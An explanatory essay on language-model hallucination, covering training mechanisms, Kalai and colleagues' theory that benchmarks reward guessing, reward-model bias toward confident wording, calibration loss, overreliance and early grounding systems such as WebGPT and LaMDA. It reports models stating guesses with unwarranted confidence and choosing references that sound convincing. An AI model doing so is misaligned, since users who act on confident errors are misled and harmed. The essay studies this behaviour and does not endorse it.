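# Confident but Wrong: Language Model Hallucination as a Product-Safety Problem Before and After ChatGPT

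## What hallucination is and why confident error is a safety problem

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and behind the written answers that now appear above many search results. These products answer questions on nearly any topic in clear, grammatical prose, and their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones. Newer models make fewer such errors. However, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, still described advanced systems as prone to false statements.

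### How a model comes to write a false sentence

Developers usually build a chatbot's model in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes both stages for GPT-4. First, developers train the model on a very large body of text from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. To continue the text "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, by the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), explains that a chatbot can choose at random among the likeliest tokens instead of always taking the top one,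 which gives its prose some of the variety of human writing.

Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI had people write example answers for the model to imitate and rank several of its own answers from best to worst. OpenAI then trained a separate model to predict those rankings and adjusted GPT-4 towards answers that the separate model scored highly. This process makes a model far more useful, but it also means that much of the polish in its answers comes from what raters liked, and a rater who does not know a fact can easily like a false answer.

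Next-word training never checks a sentence against the world. The training text has no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. A large model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows consistent patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If someone's date of birth appears once in the training text, or never, the model has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like. It can complete that sentence grammatically with a plausible month and day, whether or not the date is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such guesses persist after post-training because the usual training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

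### Terms, and a quarrel over one of them

An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world, made without reference to any supplied text. For example, researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and for his birthday. It gave three different answers to each question, all wrong.

A closed-domain hallucination is a statement that adds to or contradicts a text the model was told to rely on. OpenAI gives the example of a summary that contains information missing from the article it summarises. The added information counts as a hallucination even if it is true, because the reader assumes the article reports it. These errors are easier to check than open-domain ones, since the reader already has the article and doesn't need to find a source.

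Several other terms describe how a model could signal doubt. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives answers with 80% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedges help only if they appear mostly on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because readers can't tell which answers to doubt if the model hedges all of them.

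Grounding ties an answer to retrieved or supplied sources that a reader can inspect, but it does not make the answer true. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, opens with an example from February 2025. Google's AI Overview, the written summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact. Because the summary linked to the piece, anyone who followed the link had a fair chance of spotting the joke.

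Overreliance means trusting a model's output more than its accuracy warrants, so that errors go unnoticed. It depends on the person as much as on the product, since a wrong answer that is harmless to a pharmacist may be dangerous to her customer. Overreliance is also hard to measure because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, in which case it is a mistake to either accept or reject the whole answer.

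The word "hallucination" has many critics. Pantsar and Fabry object that human hallucination is a kind of perception, whereas a chatbot perceives nothing and its output is closer to speech, which is an action. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive, and NIST, the American standards agency, lists the risk under that name. Pantsar and Fabry answer that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Others favour "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech indifferent to truth, as in the Scientific American essay *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Pantsar and Fabry think that word carries a hidden agenda, and they prefer "factually incorrect" or "wrong". They also suspect that "hallucination" suits companies because it makes a weakness in the product sound milder. OpenAI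 continued to use the term after conceding in a footnote that it may suggest a humanlike model.

The critics seem right about the metaphor, but their replacement terms also have problems. "Bullshit" covers a chatbot's true statements as well as its false ones, so it can't be used to count errors. "Wrong" does not quite fit a true detail that a summary adds but the source article doesn't contain. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) keeps the word "hallucination" but stretches it to include flattery, oversimplification and false impressions of consensus. Those are real faults, but testers can't count them the way they count incorrect birthdays.

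### Why the person asking often cannot tell

A chatbot's false answer arrives on time and in good English, so the user may not notice the failure as they would with a kettle that leaves the water cold. Contaminated food can look fine too, but a food company can trace a bad batch and recall it. A hallucination may occur in one answer to one person, and a neighbour who words the question differently may get the right answer. There is also usually no bug to fix. Programmers speak of a bug when software does not run as they intended, and Pantsar and Fabry argue that a chatbot making a factual mistake is typically running as designed. The same design produces correct responses to most prompts and mistakes on others.

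The problem is worse because people tend to ask about things they do not know. A cardiologist would catch a false statement about a heart drug but has less reason to ask about one. The computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun describe the errors in such text as "obvious to an expert but easy to miss for anyone else". The philosopher P. D. Magnus quotes them in *On trusting chatbots*, the fullest treatment of this difficulty, which examines whether each of the methods people ordinarily use to judge a stranger's claim still works.

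One method is to look at who is speaking. An encyclopedia or a named expert has a reputation, and a human witness can be competent and sincere, but a chatbot's answer has no author who asserts it. Magnus also argues that a chatbot could not be an authority even in principle, because it models only discourse and has no independent connection to the things discourse is about. That stronger claim is open to dispute. He discusses a counterexample himself, in which researchers trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training data mixes such records with all kinds of other writing about Othello, both the game and Shakespeare's play. The weaker point, that no one asserts the chatbot's answer, does not depend on whether he is right.

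Style is another cue. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluency in a subject is decent evidence of knowledge. This inference fails for language models because their training rewards the style directly. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) found experimental support for this in the small language model that Apple puts on its devices and opens to app developers. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For three other small models, the scores were between 0.54 and 0.64.

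These models are small, and the features describe an answer's form rather than its content, so a reader who knows the subject has more information than the classifier did. But readers who don't know the subject are the ones who most need a cue. A warm tone is no better a guide to accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

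A reader can also judge a source by its track record, quizzing it on what she already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. (Magnus calls this "calibration", in a different sense from the one above.) This works with a human expert because his knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where hers does. Magnus tried the method on ChatGPT with a thesis in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers mention by name. The chatbot explained the well-known argument behind the thesis quite well, then often got the thesis itself badly wrong. A reader who trusted it because it knew the argument would have been misled about the thesis. A general accuracy figure would not tell her when to trust it either, because the error rate varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and the company may change the model between visits.

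Common sense can still help readers, but only to reject answers. In one exchange, Magnus got the answer that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" is named after James, Popper and Lewis, which anyone can see is false. When an answer sounds plausible, that is not evidence that it is true, because language models are trained to produce plausible text.

Magnus is least convincing when he argues that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, leaves a reader little better off than asking once. Anyone who had asked twice for Kalai's dissertation would have seen that something was wrong. Pandey and colleagues tested the idea by having the Apple model answer each question five times and withholding the answer when the five disagreed too much. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that does not exist, confident invented answers fell from 75% to under 3%.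 On 103 ordinary factual questions, confident errors fell from 57% to 5%, but the system now answered only 28% of the questions, and about one in six of those answers was still wrong. Repetition does expose many guesses, at least in this model, though Magnus expects that people often will not bother with it.

He cautiously concludes that the familiar methods don't work for chatbots and that nobody has yet explained what should replace them. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, concludes more harshly that generative AI is an unsafe source, so trusting it is not a route to knowledge. Philosophers call a source "unsafe" if its claims could easily have been false even when they turn out true. The term does not mean that anyone gets hurt, and several more steps lie between a false sentence and an injury or a lost court case.

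### From a false answer to harm

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to contest an eviction notice, and it answers thirty days when the law gives her ten. If she knows the rule or looks it up, the mistake does no harm. If she does neither, it becomes an undetected error, meaning a false answer that the user neither notices nor checks. She relies on it, waits three weeks, and loses her home unless the landlord relents or a court lets her file late. The false answer leads to harm only if the error goes undetected, the user acts on it, and nothing afterward prevents the damage. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), NIST also describes the risk as arising when users believe the false content.

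The chain can be written as a product:

expected harm per answer = e × (1 − c) × a × h

Here e is the response error rate, the share of answers that contain at least one major false claim; c is the share of those errors that readers catch; a is the share of uncaught errors that they act on; and h is the average harm when they do. Developers like to advertise reductions in e, but c may fall as well, because readers adapt to the product they are given.

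In a hypothetical example, model A is wrong in 10 of 100 answers, but its readers have learned to be wary and catch 8 of the errors. Model B is wrong in only 4 of 100, but its readers have come to trust it and catch just 1. Readers therefore miss 2 of A's errors and 3 of B's. If people act on the missed errors equally often and the stakes are the same, B does 50% more harm than A, despite making fewer than half as many mistakes.

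A more accurate product can therefore do more harm, though it need not. If B's readers caught 2 of its 4 errors, B would be as safe as A, and if they caught 3, it would be twice as safe. The comparison also leaves out the good done by B's six extra correct answers. But people may ask a trusted product more questions, and more important ones, which would raise the total harm even if c stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Li and colleagues call a broader version of this problem the "accuracy paradox", though they say developers should keep improving accuracy. Their argument is conceptual, and how fast vigilance falls as accuracy rises still has to be measured.

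Each link in the chain from false answer to harm has its own kind of evidence. Tests of models and audits of products count false answers. Experiments can show whether readers notice the errors and whether a wrong answer changes their decisions, while surveys and browsing records give some idea of how often people check answers outside the laboratory. Evidence of harm comes mostly from case reports and court rulings. These can establish that a particular error hurt someone, but not how often errors cause harm, because an error that nobody notices does not reach a court.

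## Theory: why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

The best-known explanation of why chatbots produce false answers comes from a September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They prove that next-word training leads a model to write some falsehoods even if every sentence it trains on is true. They then argue that many of these falsehoods survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. The proof is sound but covers a narrow class of facts. The argument about tests matters more for products but has less evidence.

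### Writing true sentences and recognising them

The proof compares writing with sorting. Every plausible text on a subject, such as a sentence that gives a person a birthday, is either valid or an error. In the sorting task, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier must label one text at a time as valid or not. Half of the texts are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the classifier accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it.

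Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output made up of errors, and err_iiv is the share of texts that the classifier mislabels. |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of errors. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output that passes the 1/|E| cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

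Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the training text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If δ is zero, another tenth of the output must fall below the cut-off, matching the rejected share of the training text. Almost all of that tenth must be errors, because there are few valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore errs about a fifth of the time, twice the classifier's error rate.

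The bound also covers answers to questions, where |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any one question and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If err_iiv is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, the model must give a wrong date at least 17% of the time.

Next-word training tends to make δ small. Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 30% of the model's output but 35% of the training text. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the marginal gain from this kind of adjustment, so it falls to zero once training can no longer improve predictions this way.

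A developer can avoid the bound by accepting a large δ. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and prints "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their theorem applies to the base model, which has been trained to predict the next word but has not yet had any post-training.

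The sorting task also helps distinguish kinds of error. Birthdays follow no pattern, so they are hard to sort however large the model is. Other errors occur because a model is poor at a learnable task. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The company's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model repeating a popular misconception is not guessing at random. Admitting uncertainty helps little with these errors, because the model may not be uncertain.

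### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory gives a number. Suppose the training text contains N examples of questions with answers. Count the questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, and divide by N. The result is the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and colleagues show,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much a sample had missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded many species only once, she has probably missed many others. Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the fraction of the sample made up of things seen exactly once.

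Suppose 20% of birthday examples are singletons. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms add up to about one percentage point, so the base model must get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing N is about 0.90, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate comes close to the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

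In this argument, a model's errors fall on facts it never saw. The singletons, which are the facts it saw once, only help to estimate how common unseen facts are. The model may remember the singletons perfectly.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result that doesn't involve questions or the option of saying "I don't know". Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write falsehoods. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will invent about half of the ones it writes.

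The 2023 theorem assumes an idealised setting in which each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, everything in the training text is true, the world does not change, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. If Alexa ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and hallucinate less. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions that allow some clues. They also argue that most of the idealisations make their result stronger, since a model that errs under perfect conditions should do no better on messy data.

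However, the theorem does not explain the best-known hallucinations, invented books and articles, because the title of a real article usually appears in many places, including its author's CV and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala accept that their bound gives no reason for a model to invent references or get arithmetic wrong, and they suggest that limited capacity may cause the invented references. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on their framework, points out that the framework also departs from ordinary speech by defining a "fact" as anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

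Most researchers treat calibration as part of the solution to hallucination, although the title of the 2023 paper can also make it sound like the cause. In the theorem, a base model is calibrated when it generates each kind of statement about as often as the training text would lead one to expect, which forces it to make things up when it lacks the facts. Calibration usually concerns a model's stated confidence, which could be used to determine when the model should decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model need not be large to do this. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model with a little ability has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

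### Why the usual tests pay for guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it lacks the fact, but most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that could be right scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

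"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks covering science, mathematics, software repair and other subjects. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

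This is good evidence that accuracy is a bad measure of reliability, but weaker evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks affect models only through developers, who choose training methods and release models partly based on benchmark scores. The paper contains no experiment in which changing the major benchmarks led developers to build more cautious models. In a later talk, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

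Training experiments support part of the argument. *TruthRL*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats "I don't know" as acceptable when the model is uncertain. The method reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks, so models do respond to this incentive when it is part of their training. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations can therefore change the reward without waiting for the industry to change its leaderboards, though its model may then score worse on them.

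### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model how sure it should be before it answers. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule that goes with it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

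The expected score for answering is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller, so the best policy is to answer only above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. Plain accuracy would give the same guess an expected score of 0.6.

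| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

At a threshold of 0.75, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results would score −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini's would score −201. This reverses the order of the two models, but a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty.

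That is why Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold, t. If testers keep the penalty for errors secret, a cautious model will score best under a harsh penalty and a bold one under a mild penalty, and developers will disagree about which penalty is right. If testers state it, the same model can adapt and do well under both. Testers can also check whether the model adapts by varying t and seeing how its errors and abstentions change. Kalai and colleagues call this adaptation behavioural calibration. It doesn't require the model to attach a percentage to every sentence, which would produce odd results such as 1/365 certainty about somebody's birthday.

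Models must also be able to follow such instructions, and one early test suggests that current models do so only roughly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. With no threshold in its instructions, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, so it answered many questions that it was more likely than not to get wrong. Given a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, since a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

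### Learning to assert by imitation

Models may also learn to guess when developers train them to imitate answers written by people, a possibility the grading argument doesn't cover. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT briefly mentioned this problem, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, explained it at length in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023.

According to The Decoder's report of the talk, Schulman described the base model as holding a web of facts from its training text. Suppose a person writes a training example that asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns only to state facts it has. Now suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and correctly answers "Solo". If that fact is missing from the model's web, the model learns to name a film even when it doesn't have the answer. A true answer in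 the training data can therefore teach a model to make things up. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, since the small model has fewer facts.

Goldberg (2023) developed the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Memorising the answer about Han Solo does little harm in itself, but such training is meant to make the model generalise, and here it teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Invented answers are usually wrong, so a good scorer will discourage them. Goldberg suggested a high reward for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for wrong answers, though he warned that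 the balance was hard to get right. Kalai and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for benchmarks more than two years later.

Readers raised two good objections in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One argued that training which adjusts the whole network might add the missing fact, so the model would learn about *Solo* rather than learn to bluff. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which a model trained by imitation hallucinated less than one also trained with reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that this held only for the largest model and by a small margin.

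Later experiments support this mechanism. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model did learn the new facts, so the first objection is partly right, but it learned them slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion as it learned them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers its trainers gave to unfamiliar examples. If the trainers answered those examples with "I don't know", the model tends to say it too. This is encouraging because developers can change those answers, but they must first find out which examples are unfamiliar to the model.

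Imitation cannot fully explain why models guess. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that overconfident false predictions appear during pretraining, as a model begins to learn facts about the people in its training text.

### What raters reward

Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, but according to The Decoder, he acknowledged that human approval tracks "what's convincing, what sounds right". Ranking two answers also doesn't show how much better one is than the other.

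*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for a preference for confident wording in four public collections of ratings. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Phrases of doubt were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatically certain text. Raters therefore seem to dislike hedging more than they like certainty, though the preference is small. The hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, since the comparisons did not control for content.

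Raters' small preferences can grow in training because developers train the chatbot to score well with a reward model, a separate model that predicts raters' rankings. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested one public reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Consistent with this, OpenAI's older GPT-3 models and Meta's LLaMA-2 produced more phrases of doubt than of certainty before reinforcement learning, and the reverse afterwards.

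*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong answers, although a sensible scorer should do the reverse. Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) similarly found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with a higher numerical confidence attached, whether or not the answer was good.

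This bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' internal numbers that corresponds to hedging and removed it. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong. Flattery, which they also studied, was harder to reduce this way.

### How post-training changes calibration

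If training rewards confident wording, confidence should become a poorer guide to accuracy. The classic example is GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of its performance on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and that this match, called calibration, became worse after reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same kind of decline. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that chatbots are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. It attributes the decline to developers seldom measuring calibration and so doing nothing to protect it.

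Automatic grading, like human rating, can make models overconfident. Developers now often train models on problems with checkable answers, where software rewards a correct result and gives nothing for an incorrect one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way. The model's accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This training uses the same right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize in benchmarks.

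Further training can repair the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further trained a small Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, using example answers that included examples of judging its own work. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell to 3.4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on the same data did not fix the underlying problem.

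Schulman blamed imitation for bluffing and hoped that reinforcement learning would fix it. The Qwen results don't contradict him, because he had in mind a reward that punishes bluffs and those experiments used one that doesn't. Imitation can also help or hurt, depending on whether the examples match what the model knows. Some common kinds of post-training therefore make models overconfident, while others can correct the problem.

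### Objections

One complaint is that the 2025 paper repackages old work. Machine-learning researchers have long studied selective prediction, in which a program may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) cites SelectiveNet, a 2019 neural network with a built-in option to reject a question. Exam boards have also penalised wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues list Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a generally friendly review in The Algorithmic Bridge, also remarks that the central idea "isn't new".

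The complaint is fair about the scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues admit. They instead claim credit for proposing to put stated thresholds into the main benchmarks, where previous researchers had mostly built separate hallucination tests that developers could ignore. The mathematical link between writing and sorting does appear to be new. But persuading the owners of popular benchmarks to change them is a political task, and The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that competing companies will welcome scores that publicize their products' flaws.

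Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield makes a commercial objection. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he accepts that a confidence threshold would reduce hallucinations but thinks users would hate the result. Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports his example that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, people used to confident answers might go elsewhere. Xing adds that a model needs more computing to work out how sure to be than to simply give an overconfident answer.

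He may be right about some users, but this is a prediction about customers, and the threshold need not be the same for all of them. A person looking for film suggestions can accept a low t, while a pharmacist should want a high one. A model that is unsure of a precise answer can also do something other than stay silent. It can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant, or say "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". OpenAI also released a model that declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA, although those questions are harder than most questions people ask. Caution can still make a model much less useful. When Pandey and colleagues made Apple's small model withhold inconsistent answers, it left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

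A more serious technical difficulty is that a threshold only filters out answers in which the model has low confidence. The Algorithmic Bridge gives the example of a well-known riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car accident and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother. If the riddle is changed so that the mother dies, the obvious answer is the father, but models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. They applied the familiar pattern to a case it doesn't fit. If a model is 95% confident in such an answer, a 90% threshold will let it through. Stated thresholds should therefore prevent many guesses about birthdays but far fewer confident misconceptions.

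Long answers are also a problem for the theory, which classifies each response as right, wrong or an abstention. A biography may contain forty true statements and two false ones. Kalai and colleagues can count any response containing a falsehood as an error, but they concede that degrees of error would be more natural. Schulman raised a similar problem in 2023. According to The Decoder, his example was a single mistake in 100 lines of code.

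Finally, many chatbots now search the web or run other software before they answer, and critics argue that the bounds don't describe such systems. This seems correct for the singleton bound, which limits what a model can know from its training text. A model that looks up a birthday does not need to have learned it. Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis supports consulting a database of facts. Kalai and colleagues reply that their point about grading still holds, because it concerns how testers score an answer and not how the model found it. If a search turns up nothing useful and the test gives no credit for saying so, the model still scores best by guessing.

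## Inside developers before ChatGPT

Developers knew that language models could give confident false answers well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the year before, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind each published measurements of the problem, and researchers at OpenAI warned that people might trust a more accurate system too much. It is harder to establish how much this knowledge influenced the companies' decisions about what to release, because they did not publish their deliberations.

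### Models that looked things up

One remedy is to let a model consult sources instead of relying on what it learned in training. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a text-only web browser to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted and listed them as references. To train the model, people answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser for it to imitate, and raters compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers. The references were partly to help the raters, since checking a claim against a quoted passage is much easier than researching it from scratch.

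Nakano and colleagues tested the best version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. ("I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.) It did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. TruthfulQA is a poor measure of how often a model invents facts, and they did not measure that directly because their raters had trouble spotting subtle inventions. Ordinary users, who are not paid to look for errors, would probably miss more.

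WebGPT, the model with the browser, also abstained less than GPT-3. GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions when its instructions encouraged caution, while WebGPT almost always gave an answer, sometimes from an unreliable page. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

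Nakano and colleagues also worried about the citations. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because they came with references. People already tend to defer to automated systems, so users might rely on WebGPT too much, an early version of what Li and colleagues later called the accuracy paradox. Training could make the problem worse by encouraging the model to pick references that raters found convincing, even if those references gave a one-sided picture of the evidence.

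The paper recommended documenting these limits and, in its discussion of bias, suggested that limiting access might be important. When ChatGPT came out eleven months later, it could not cite its sources, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Leaving out citations avoided the false authority they can give an answer, but it also removed the easiest way for readers to check one. Several people worked on both systems, including John Schulman, Jacob Hilton and Christina Kim.

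Google was working on the same problem. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a chatbot that consulted a search system, and they defined a measure called groundedness:

groundedness = responses whose claims an authoritative source can support ÷ all responses that make claims about the outside world

LaMDA drafted a reply, then ran searches to check it and revised the draft. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft claimed that she had inspired Miró. Gascoigne did not have a solo exhibition until the early 1970s, late in Miró's career, so the claim is doubtful even though it sounds plausible. The searches found no support for it, and the model replaced it with a sourced statement that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

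With this procedure, LaMDA reached a groundedness of 73.2%, meaning that raters could not find support for more than a quarter of the responses that made factual claims. Some of those claims may have been true, and Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that a source can also be wrong. People with access to the same search tools did far better. In a separate trial, LaMDA played the role of Mount Everest to teach facts about the mountain, and about 30% of its responses contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

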